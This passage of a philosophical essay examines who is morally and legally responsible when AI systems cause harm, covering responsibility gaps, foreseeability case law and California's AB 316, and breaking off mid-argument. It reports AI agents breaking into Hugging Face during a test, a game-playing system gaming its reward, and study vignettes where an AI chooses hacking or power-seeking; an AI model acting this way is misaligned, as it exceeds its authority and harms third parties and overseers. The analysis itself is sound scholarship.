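# Moral responsibility for a catastrophe caused by AI systems, and regret over risks that were foreseen but uncertain

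## What it means to hold a person responsible

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and their action, or its result, that makes it appropriate for others to call them to account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from responsibility in the sense of an obligation, as in "one country has a responsibility to help another." Philosophers have written far more about blame than about praise, and most of their examples are small, such as a broken vase or a switch that unexpectedly sets off an explosion.

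The same relation is at issue when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes a catastrophe and people ask who, if anyone, is to blame. Some candidates are familiar from other disasters, such as the careless engineer or the executive who ignored a warning. A less familiar one is the person who saw the danger and, in trying to avert or delay it, helped to bring it about. Such a person can truthfully say that they feared this outcome, and it is unclear whether that counts for or against them. As of October 2026, no AI system has caused a catastrophe, so nobody has had to make that defence. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, have done real but limited harm. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents undergoing a test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

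### Five kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed that "responsible" has several meanings with a story about a sea captain, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of his ship. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, and he had behaved irresponsibly throughout the voyage. In order, these mean that the captain had a duty, caused a loss, was of sound mind and lacked a virtue. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on Hart's list to sort out accidents that involve AI. Five relations matter for judging a person, and an ordinary road accident contains them all.

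A woman is driving to work when her brakes fail at a junction, and her car hits a cyclist and breaks his leg.

The driver is causally responsible for the broken leg because she contributed to it, whether or not she did anything wrong. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together are sufficient for the result. Her driving, the failed brakes, the wet road and the cyclist's presence make up such a set, and without her driving the rest would not have been sufficient. Many things can count as causes under this test, perhaps including the garage that last serviced the car. Calling something a cause in this sense does not assign blame, though people readily take it that way. NHS England guidance, which Porter and colleagues mention, advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether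 because of its association with blame and liability.

A person is blameworthy if they are a fitting target of blame, which includes resentment, indignation and the demand for an apology. The collision alone does not establish whether the driver is blameworthy. If a garage checked her brakes the week before and missed a hidden fault, the cyclist has no ground for resenting her. If a warning light had been on for two weeks and she kept putting off the repair, the injury and her causal role are the same, but she failed to take the care she owed to other people on the road.

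Either way, the driver owes the cyclist an explanation when he asks what happened. This duty to explain oneself is called answerability, and a person can have it without being to blame. *The Roots of Responsibility* (2022), a short essay, takes the criminal trial as its model, in which the demand for an explanation comes first and a penalty follows only if the explanation fails. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, likewise treats the ability to explain oneself as more basic than exposure to blame. He imagines someone hitting a man, who falls and knocks over a third person. The falling man has nothing to justify, because he did not knock anyone over for a reason, unless he could have done something on the way down to prevent it, such as shouting a warning. The driver, by contrast, chose to drive and can say why.

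Being liable means owing compensation or facing punishment under the law. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of the sort the duty was meant to prevent. The driver who ignored the warning light probably meets all four conditions. The driver whose car had a hidden defect committed no breach, but the cyclist may have a claim against the manufacturer, since product liability can be strict, meaning it requires no fault. If a driver was negligent while driving for work, her employer may have to pay as well. Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability, which is hard to reconcile with the employer's case, since he may have contributed nothing to the crash beyond hiring her. A driver who ignores the warning light but happens to hit nobody may still deserve blame, though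 she owes no compensation.

The last of the five is forward-looking. Before the accident the driver had a duty to keep her brakes in order, and after it she has a duty to stop, call an ambulance and help put things right. Her duty to help put things right is contested if she was not at fault, because results depend on luck and it seems unfair to burden people with their luck. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, answers that people often may, and sometimes must, risk an outcome they would be wrong to choose. Whoever takes such a risk owns it, in his phrase, and if it leads to harm they own the harm as well, without necessarily deserving blame for it. He uses driving as an example. Other people put up with dangerous traffic partly because drivers accept some of the burden when things go wrong, and a person who stands to gain from a risky activity has little ground to complain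 about bearing its losses.

This is persuasive for drivers, who share the roads under rules everyone knows. It applies less easily to a risk that one company takes with the lives of people who never entered such an arrangement. After a car crash, a broken leg can mend and an insurer can pay for lost wages, but a catastrophe may leave little that anyone could repair and few people to compensate, so most of the forward-looking duty has to be met beforehand.

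### Control and knowledge

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that praise and blame belong to voluntary acts, and that compulsion and ignorance make an act involuntary. In *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Rudy-Hiller (2022) describes the usual modern version of this view, in which a person is open to praise or blame for an action if and only if they had enough control over it and the right kind of awareness of it.

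The control condition excuses less than people in hard positions tend to claim. Aristotle counts an act as compelled when its origin lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. Sleepwalking may count too. In 1987 Kenneth Parks drove 14 miles to his in-laws' house and killed his mother-in-law; his lawyers argued that he had been asleep throughout, and the court acquitted him. Acting from fear of something worse is different, as when a ship's crew throws the cargo overboard in a storm. No one would do that for its own sake, but any sensible person would do it to save the ship. Aristotle calls such an act mixed but closer to voluntary, because the crew had the power to do it or not. People who act under that sort of pressure may deserve praise if what they gained was worth what they gave up, or pardon if the pressure was more than human nature can stand,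 but he adds that there are some acts a person ought to die rather than commit. Modern criminal law also bars a defendant from pleading duress if he voluntarily put himself where threats were likely, for instance by joining a violent gang. *The Roots of Responsibility* traces this restriction back to Aristotle.

The knowledge condition excludes people who did not know what they were doing. Aristotle's examples include a man who fires a catapult when he meant only to demonstrate it, and someone who kills a patient with a drink meant to save him. These people are excused because they were ignorant of particular facts. In his view, ignorance of right and wrong is no excuse, and neither is ignorance that is the person's own fault, through drink or carelessness. He also makes a distinction that modern accounts mostly omit. An act done in ignorance is involuntary if the person is later pained by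 what happened, and merely "not voluntary" if they feel no regret.

Aristotle's ignorant agents are wrong about a fact, such as whether a spear has a button on its point. Much dangerous conduct fits neither his description of knowledge nor his description of ignorance. A driver who knows that her brakes fail once in a thousand stops is aware of the danger, but she does not know that they will fail at this stop. Porter and colleagues widen the condition to cover consequences the person could reasonably have foreseen. This covers the driver, but leaves open how likely a consequence must be before it counts.

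Both conditions have critics. Angela Smith, George Sher and others whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups as attributionists hold that we may blame people for things outside their control if those things reflect their judgements or attitudes. Opponents reply that this reduces blame to little more than a bad mark. An older worry is that if earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything a person does, nobody has the control that blame requires. That worry, if sound, applies equally to the arsonist and the driver with the hidden fault, so it doesn't help us distinguish between them. Derk Pereboom rejects the idea that people deserve blame, but he would keep some blaming practices because they protect potential victims and help repair relationships.

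### Justification and excuse

Blame requires wrongdoing as well as control and knowledge. A surgeon who cuts a patient open has both control and knowledge, but is not to blame unless making the cut was wrong. The requirement of wrongdoing separates two kinds of defence.

J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956–57) gives the standard account of the difference between justifications and excuses. A person accused of doing something bad offers a justification if they admit doing it but argue that it was right, sensible, or at least permissible in the circumstances. They offer an excuse if they admit that it was bad but argue that it is unfair to say flatly that they did it, because they slipped, for example, or someone nudged them. If you drop a tea-tray, you can justify it by saying that the crash stopped a quarrel from breaking out, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp. Austin points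 out that the word "blame" blurs the two. Someone who blames you for breaking a vase may disapprove of the breaking, which calls for a justification, or may hold you responsible for a breaking that everyone already deplores, which calls for an excuse. He also warns that few excuses clear a person completely, and that most replace a serious charge with a lesser one, such as clumsiness.

Gardner had earlier used reasons to explain the difference between justification and excuse, in *The Mark of Responsibility* (2003). A person with a justification had adequate reasons for the act. A person with an excuse lacked adequate reasons for the act but had them for the fear or belief that prompted it. His example is someone who strays onto a film set, takes the staged fight for a real one and injures an actor in supposed self-defence. This person had adequate reasons for the fear but not for the injury.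 The distinction may be too neat for someone who acts on excellent evidence that turns out to be misleading. On Gardner's account this person seems to have an excuse, but anyone who thinks that people ought to do what their evidence supports will say that the act needed no excuse. Baron remarks in *Excuses, Excuses* that writers on the subject have found it hard to agree on what the difference is.

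People care which defence they use, and not only for tactical reasons. In England in the early 1990s, some women who had killed abusive partners could have avoided a murder conviction by pleading diminished responsibility, on psychiatric evidence. Campaigners for these women wanted the defence of provocation, though it was harder to win. Gardner's explanation for this preference is that a woman who pleaded provocation could argue that her anger was reasonable, and so answer for herself as a sane adult, whereas pleading diminished responsibility meant attributing the killing to her mental condition. An executive who says that the market left her no choice is also, whether or not she notices, giving up the claim to answer for herself.

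Whether an excuse fits also depends on how we describe the act. Austin discusses Finney, an asylum attendant whom an English court acquitted of manslaughter in 1874. Believing that his patient had got out of the bath, Finney turned the wrong tap and scalded the man to death. We can say that he turned on the hot tap by mistake and that the scalding was a result. We can also include the result in the description of the act and say that he scalded the patient, but then "by mistake" fits less well. Similarly, if someone releases a dangerous AI system and it kills people, we may describe her decision as taking a risk or as killing those people, and the two descriptions call for different defences.

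### Judging the act and judging the person

A justification defends the act, while an excuse protects the person from blame even though the act was wrong. This makes sense only if judging the act and judging the person are separate. Susan Wolf, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes judging the moral quality of an event with which someone is associated from judging the quality of the individual herself. P. F. Strawson's explanation of resentment shows that the second judgement depends on the attitude an act expresses. We react to an accidental injury quite differently from the same injury inflicted out of contempt, because we respond to the other person's attitude towards us.

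A father who speeds to hospital with a feverish child and hits a cyclist may have acted wrongly out of a concern that nobody would want him to lack. The blog post *excuses and responsibility* (2008) calls this blameless wrongdoing. Its defence of the idea, familiar to consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, is that the dispositions that lead to the best conduct overall will sometimes lead to a bad act. A person can also do the right thing without deserving credit, as when a driver stops for a cyclist only because a police car is behind him. Aristotle, in the fifth book of the *Ethics*, connects the judgement of the act with the judgement of the person in one case: he takes a deliberate choice to harm another to show that the doer is unjust. Accepting a risk of harm in order to reduce a larger risk is not obviously a deliberate choice to harm.

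### The director case

These ideas can all be applied to an invented case. A woman directs an AI laboratory, and a rival laboratory is going to launch a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills people on a vast scale. If the director builds first, with better safeguards, the rival will not launch, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. If she holds back and campaigns for a pause, there is a 30% chance that the parties agree on one, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 2%. If they don't agree, the rival launches and the chance is 10%, so the overall risk of holding back is 7.6%. She builds, and the catastrophe happens.

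Was the catastrophe her doing, or the system's, given that nobody at the laboratory chose how it behaved? She foresaw a catastrophe as possible but unlikely. Is that enough knowledge for blame, and was she entitled to trust figures like these? If she had held back and the rival's system had killed people, she would have allowed deaths rather than caused them. Would that have been better, even if the risk was higher? Was building the system the right decision at the time, if 6% was the lowest risk available? What if a pause would also have led to deaths, by delaying medicines that AI might have found? It may matter that she tried to avert the danger by creating one herself, and that she had joined the race before she used it as a justification. Her engineers and investors also contributed, and each of them could say that someone else would have taken their place. If the same system had run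 without incident, which was far more likely on her figures, would she have been any less to blame? If she did nothing wrong, how should she feel about the people who died?

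## When the AI system, not the person, does the harm

The director built the system, but neither she nor anyone else at her laboratory chose what it did. Some philosophers think that when a machine does something its makers neither chose nor foresaw, nobody may be to blame for the harm. They call this a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that this is fair only if they can predict the machine's behaviour. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, but a learning system derives its behaviour from data, and the people who trained it often cannot explain a particular output, let alone foresee it. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which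 he considers unrealistic, or live with the gap.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender, which would be a war crime if a human pilot did it. He argued against holding the designers, the officer who ordered the aircraft into action or the machine itself responsible. The designers may have warned that the aircraft would make its own choices, the officer never ordered an attack on surrendering soldiers, and there is no meaningful way to punish a machine. Sparrow also thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

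Together, the two papers suggest the following argument:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of a learning system cannot control or foresee some of the particular things it does.
3. The system itself is not a fitting target of blame.
4. There is nobody else to blame.
5. So when one of those things causes harm, nobody is to blame for it.

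A lack of blame is a gap only if somebody ought to be to blame, which is why nobody worries about a responsibility gap when lightning kills a walker. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) summarises John Danaher's 2016 argument for worrying about machines. The public looks to the law to manage its wish for retribution. If robots cause harm for which nobody deserves punishment, people will be disappointed and may stop trusting the law. Danaher called this a retribution gap. Steven Kraaijeveld replied that the wish for retribution does not survive scrutiny, but even an irrational wish can cause trouble when the law frustrates it. Peter Königs replied more convincingly that fines, bans and other sanctions can be justified by their future effects, and that these may be enough to satisfy the public. Gogoshin doubts that practices of blame are worth protecting, given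 the harm they do, and would rather look at the people and agendas behind AI.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguished four responsibility gaps, only one of which concerns blame. That one is the culpability gap, which exists when nobody can fairly be blamed, and it is the gap Matthias had in mind. A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot understand or explain to one another why something they took part in happened. If those people are officials who owe citizens an explanation, there is a public accountability gap. An active responsibility gap exists before anything goes wrong, when the people who design or use a system are not aware of their duties or not motivated to carry them out. One of these gaps can exist without the others. For example, a minister may be plainly to blame for buying an opaque system that refuses people their benefits, while no official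 can tell a claimant why it refused hers. Similarly, the director could perhaps not explain why her system killed people, even though she could explain why she built it.

### Choosing to use a machine that nobody can predict

The second premise is true of many learning systems, but its critics object that it concerns the wrong thing. A company may have no control over a particular output, but it controls whether to release the system, and it can know in advance that some outputs will be bad. Similarly, a driver who knows that her brakes sometimes fail has a poor excuse if she says she did not expect them to fail at this stop. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer defended a view of this kind in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017), arguing that everyday ideas about responsibility are adequate for learning systems.

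This reply is compatible with Matthias's own conclusion. He says that society could avoid the gap by giving up learning machines, but considers this unrealistic. That may well be true of a whole society giving up all of them, but one company can decline to release one system, or release it later and with fewer permissions.

The reply leaves open whether the company is to blame for taking the risk, for the deaths that followed, or for both. It also does not identify anyone to blame when the risk was reasonable. If a hospital uses a diagnostic system after careful tests show that it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, and a patient dies because of one of its rare errors, the hospital controlled the decision to use it but may have done nothing wrong. Königs accepts that nobody is to blame in such cases and does not see this as a problem. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility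 Gap* (2021), argued that there are several ways to hold people responsible, and that some of them remain available where blame is out of place. Neither answer is much use to a patient or customer who was never told that the system was unpredictable and who bears a risk that someone else judged reasonable.

The director is in a weaker position than the hospital. Matthias's argument applies to harms that surprise the makers, but she estimated a 6% chance of catastrophe before she built anything. Although she didn't know how it would happen, she controlled whether the system existed. Her best defence is that building it was the safer choice, because the rival would otherwise have launched. With this defence, she would accept that the choice was hers and argue that it was justified.

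### Responsibility without fault

Other critics accept that there may be nobody to blame but hold that somebody is still responsible. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener defends what he calls strict moral answerability. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm, with or without fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that sort of harm. All drivers have an obligation to guard against injuring people, so the driver with the hidden brake defect must answer to the cyclist, though she may have little to say except that she did her best and it was not enough.

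Many philosophers who write about answerability disagree. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects the quality of their judgement, and the accident reflects nothing about this driver's judgement. Kiener's argument against him draws on Gardner, who holds that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Kiener thinks that an obligation to guard against harm similarly persists when precautions fail. The driver should still acknowledge her part and assure the cyclist that she took care. If she shrugged the injury off as bad luck that had nothing to do with her, she would be treating him with disrespect. Kiener claims only that answerability explains such cases best, not that this proves his view. A sceptic could say that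 the driver owes the cyclist concern, but that owing concern does not make her responsible for the injury.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. On Kiener's view, Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and so must any testers, designers and regulators who contributed. He concludes that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility. This creates a dilemma, because it is impractical to call everyone to account, and arbitrary and unjust to single out a few.

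One objection is that Matthias and Sparrow were asking about blame. Kiener replies that there is a gap only if something is missing and people need it. Once there is a fair system for making people answer, he says, it is unclear what blame would add, though it may still be due if an inquiry uncovers fault. This is plausible for a road accident, where an honest explanation may be most of what the victim wants. It is harder to accept after a catastrophe, when the people with the strongest claim to an answer may be dead. The director also couldn't just say that she did her best and was unlucky, because she accepted a 6% chance of this result on behalf of people she never consulted. Being answerable means she must defend that decision, but we would still have to judge whether her defence succeeds.

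Trystan Goetze argued in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that people who make computer systems are morally entangled with them. Their work is so closely tied to what a system does that they ought to take responsibility for the harm it causes, whether or not they were at fault. This view fits how a conscientious engineer might feel about a fatal error in her code. It leaves open how far the entanglement extends, for example whether it includes someone who labelled training data for a month. It also leaves open what taking responsibility could involve when nobody can repair the damage.

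Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Armies and companies would then know whom to hold to account. However, agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. If an officer who accepted responsibility had no say in how the robot worked or where it went, punishing him would look more like scapegoating.

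The third premise, that a machine is not a fitting target of blame, also has critics. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim that there would be no appropriate subject of punishment when a sophisticated robot does harm. But even if an AI system could deserve punishment, its makers would be no less responsible, just as a man who hires an assassin is no less guilty because the assassin is guilty too. Kiener quotes Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is not a pie, where each person's slice shrinks as more people share it.

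### Tools, animals, children and employees

People have long had to decide who is responsible when one person's actions lead to harm through an object or another person. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), the law has so far classed AI systems as objects wherever it has addressed the question. When an object does harm, modern law either traces the harm to a person or treats it as an act of God.

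The simplest approach is to treat an AI system as a tool. If someone hits a man with a hammer, the person who swung it is responsible, and if the head flies off because of a bad weld, the manufacturer is liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes a case in which a Canadian tribunal took this approach to a chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal regarded it as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

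The comparison between an AI system and a tool such as a hammer breaks down when the system chooses its own means, because it may choose ones its owner would have forbidden. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, once trained a system to score points in a boat-racing game. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts, the system learned to drive in circles in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this earned more points than winning. The committee maintains that AI systems are tools, but also expects that some of their actions will eventually be impossible to trace to a human design choice.

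Animals act on their own, and people don't blame a dog for biting. The law makes owners of dangerous animals strictly liable, which seems a good model for anyone who keeps something powerful and unpredictable. An AI developer has more to answer for than a tiger's owner, though, because the owner did not design the tiger, while the developer chooses what to train a system on, which behaviour to reward and what access to give it. People also know roughly what a tiger can do and how strong a fence it needs, but a developer may not know what a new system can do or what would contain it.

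A child understands instructions and can carry them out in ways that nobody expected. *Killer Robots* itself compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, as *If Robots Kill, Who is to Blame?* notes. Child soldiers have wills of their own but are not fully responsible for what they do. Most people would readily blame the commander who gave a child a rifle, which suggests we should look at who sent the machine into battle before we conclude that nobody is to blame. Ordinary parents are a weaker comparison, because they bring up a child for the child's own sake and gradually hand responsibility over. A company builds an AI system for a purpose and may sell thousands of copies, and no one expects those copies to take over the company's responsibility.

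In the work it does, an AI agent is most like an employee. Employers are liable for harm that employees do within the scope of their job, but usually not for harm outside it. The Assembly committee wonders whether owners of rogue AI systems will argue that the system exceeded its duties. The rule makes sense for a human employee, because a delivery driver who uses the van for a robbery has made his own decision, and the police can arrest him. When an AI agent exceeds its instructions, there is no person in the driver's position, so if the law also excused the owner, the victim would have no one to sue.

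### How people assign cause and blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report five studies of how ordinary people judge these cases. They recruited almost 700 people in the United Kingdom and the United States through an online platform. Each participant read a short story in which a person and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants then rated the person and the AI system from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the loss, was to blame for it and could have foreseen it. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution.

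The stories varied who chose what. In the misuse story, the user told the AI to make money by hacking banks. In a misalignment story, the user asked it only to make money, and the AI chose hacking by itself. In another, the AI set its own goal of gaining power and hacked the banks to pay for it. A later study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. The average ratings for blame were as follows:

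| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 25 |

Participants blamed whichever party had chosen the crime, but they blamed humans more than AIs. A human who responded to an innocent request by robbing banks received a blame rating of 94, while an AI that did the same received 74. When both took part in the plan, the human received more blame, whether for giving the order or carrying it out. The user's rating was almost the same whether the AI chose only the means or also the goal.

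The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the misuse story, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the misalignment story, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both stories, and its ratings for cause and blame did not differ significantly between the two. Adding the developer reduced the user's ratings, especially in the misalignment story, but hardly affected the AI's. People who see a machine as the main cause evidently still hold a company responsible. The director would presumably object that she built first to reduce a danger, not to win a market. None of the stories tested whether that motive makes a difference.

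Carro and Lagnado say they aim to describe how people judge these cases, not to prescribe how they should, and their fifth study shows why the distinction matters. It retold the misalignment story but described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and an agentic tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. A more detailed description of the software should not change how much blame the user deserves. Participants also blamed the AI freely, but this does not show that an AI can deserve blame. The results still matter in practice because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. Their scope is limited, though, since every story concerned the same crime and participants rated fictional events that the researchers had spelled out for them.

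### What California's law changes

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm a plaintiff alleges. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by EPIC, a group that campaigns on privacy. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used this defence successfully, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried and failed.

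The law is narrow. Suppose a pharmacy's AI system doubles a patient's dose and she falls seriously ill. The pharmacy cannot defend itself by saying that the system acted alone. But if the patient sues for negligence, she must still prove duty, breach and causation, and the pharmacy may still present evidence that the error was unforeseeable or that the software supplier was more at fault.

TechNet, which represents technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce warned that the bill might prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The California Legislature's *AB 316*, an analysis prepared for the Senate floor, records that the Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. Earlier in the year, the Assembly's analysts had expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably.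 The final text is less favourable to claimants because it expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. Defendants can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm by itself, but they may still argue that nobody could have known it would.

If nobody was negligent and no rule of strict liability applies, the patient still loses the case. The law bars a defendant from using a particular excuse in a civil claim, but it doesn't settle whether anyone is morally to blame.

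### Calling an agent "rogue"

Defendants in Californian courts can no longer use an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but companies and journalists still describe incidents this way. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, many called the agents "rogue" or "misaligned". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that this language helps the company. In their view, what a model does is simply the result of human processes and decisions, so an investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved has already accepted the company's account. They would begin with what managers knew and did, such as the decision to resume the evaluation two days after an alert revealed a serious compromise.

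The attribution experiment gives this objection some support. If people blame a user less because they have read more about the software, then a long technical account of an agent's behaviour could well draw attention away from the people in charge. However, participants still held the developer responsible when the AI chose the crime itself. They had read a plain statement of what the developer had done, which is what Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to produce.

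The best reply is that "rogue" describes something real. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, just as nobody told Amodei's boat to drive in circles. Saying that the attack was simply the result of human decisions is an exaggeration, because it leaves out how the agents got from their task to the attack. Investigators need to know how that happened to prevent another attack and to judge the managers, since it bears on what they could have foreseen.

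This reply is a good reason to study how agents behave, but it does not excuse the managers. If the agents' behaviour was predictable, the managers should have foreseen it. If it was not, they need a good reason for having run agents that could reach other companies' systems.

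## What the person foresaw or should have foreseen

Whether OpenAI's managers should have foreseen the attack depends partly on what "foresee" means. A person foresees a harm if they expect it or see it as possible. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in their place would have seen it as possible, whether or not they did. Suppose a woman lights a bonfire beside her neighbour's shed in a dry August. If she worries beforehand that sparks will reach the shed, she foresees the shed catching fire. If she never thinks about the shed, the harm is still foreseeable, because a reasonable person would have thought about it. But nobody would blame her for ignoring the conceivable risk that the smoke will confuse a pilot and bring down an aircraft.

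Criminal lawyers often grade wrongdoing by what the person foresaw. Someone causes a harm knowingly if they are practically certain it will happen, recklessly if they are aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and take it anyway, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. The director can't claim she overlooked the danger, since she put its probability at 6%. If taking that risk was unjustified, she was reckless. A developer who never looked for the danger might be only negligent, though it would be odd to blame them less because they didn't look.

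### How to describe the harm

In October 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship in Sydney Harbour, carelessly let furnace oil spill into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf where a repair company, Morts Dock, had men welding. The manager stopped the work, made enquiries, and let it resume once he was satisfied that oil floating on water would not burn. Two days later the oil caught fire and damaged the wharf and two ships.

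Morts Dock sued the company that had chartered the *Wagon Mound*. Under an older English rule, a careless person had to pay for every direct consequence of their carelessness. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, rejected this rule and held that a careless person is liable only for the kinds of harm that were foreseeable. Anyone could have foreseen that the oil would foul the slipways, but the trial judge had found that the charterer could not reasonably have known it would catch fire, so Morts Dock recovered nothing for the fire.

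Under this rule, much depends on what counts as a kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in an Edinburgh street. A lamp fell in while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen an explosion, but the House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a factory worker let a cover slip into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as something different and rejected the man's claim. Both victims suffered a foreseeable injury in an unforeseeable way, and it is hard to see why only the boy should have won.

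The same difficulty arises with AI. "The agents may do some damage" covers almost anything, but nobody could have predicted exactly which weaknesses OpenAI's agents would exploit and in what order. A sensible compromise is to choose a description that would have pointed a reasonable person to a particular precaution. "The agents may get into systems outside the test" is specific enough, because it is a reason to isolate the agents and watch them closely. On this approach, a developer can foresee unauthorised access without foreseeing how it will happen.

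Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reaches a compatible conclusion about the law. He thinks existing liability rules need only limited changes, and rejects the common view that AI is too unpredictable for them. Courts already decide whether a doctor's mistake harmed a patient who might not have recovered anyway, and he considers the uncertainty about AI similar.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, are less confident. They imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a routine report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. They argue that the system's independence makes it hard to show that any human foresaw or intended the copying. They propose that courts treat the system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety features as evidence about the people behind it. Safety features are good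 evidence because people choose them, but the system's ability to predict consequences is weaker evidence because its makers may not have known what it could predict.

### Small risks of grave harm

The owners of the two damaged ships also sued the charterer over the same fire, and in 1966 they won on different evidence. Morts Dock had little reason to prove that the fire was foreseeable, because that would have made its own welding look careless and could have defeated its claim. The shipowners, who did not have this problem, persuaded the Privy Council that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small but real risk of fire. Spilling the oil served no purpose, and the crew could have stopped it at no expense.

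The Privy Council contrasted this with *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball had hit a woman outside the ground. Batsmen had hit a ball that far only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords found the club not negligent. The Privy Council explained that people may disregard a small risk if they have a good reason, such as the expense of removing it, but not if they could easily remove it. So the director can't dismiss a catastrophe merely because it is unlikely, and she has to say how difficult or expensive it would be to avoid.

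In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor. On his account, it is negligent not to take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Suppose a company could make a test safe by spending $5 million on containment, and that without it there is a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million, so the company is negligent if it doesn't spend the $5 million. If the containment would only reduce the chance to 0.6%, it would prevent an expected loss of $4 million, and the company could reasonably decide against it.

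Liability for negligence gives a company a full incentive to take precautions only if it could pay for the accident. If a company worth $200 million has a 1% chance of causing an accident, its expected loss in court is at most $2 million, however much harm the accident would do. Skipping a precaution that costs more than $2 million can still be negligent, but it saves the company money. A catastrophe is an extreme version of this problem, because no company, insurer or government might be able to pay for it, and few people might be left to sue.

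There is also no obvious figure for the loss. If we set it at $1,000 trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe justifies a precaution that costs just under $1 million. Whether a precaution is justified then depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can measure. A company with a product to release has an interest in low estimates, and a developer who has never tested for a danger may believe those estimates.

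### Not knowing because one did not look

If a developer doesn't know about a danger because she failed to look for it, it seems natural to blame her for what happens. Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), argued that such blame is much harder to justify than it seems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who does wrong without knowing that it is wrong is to blame for it only if they are to blame for not knowing.
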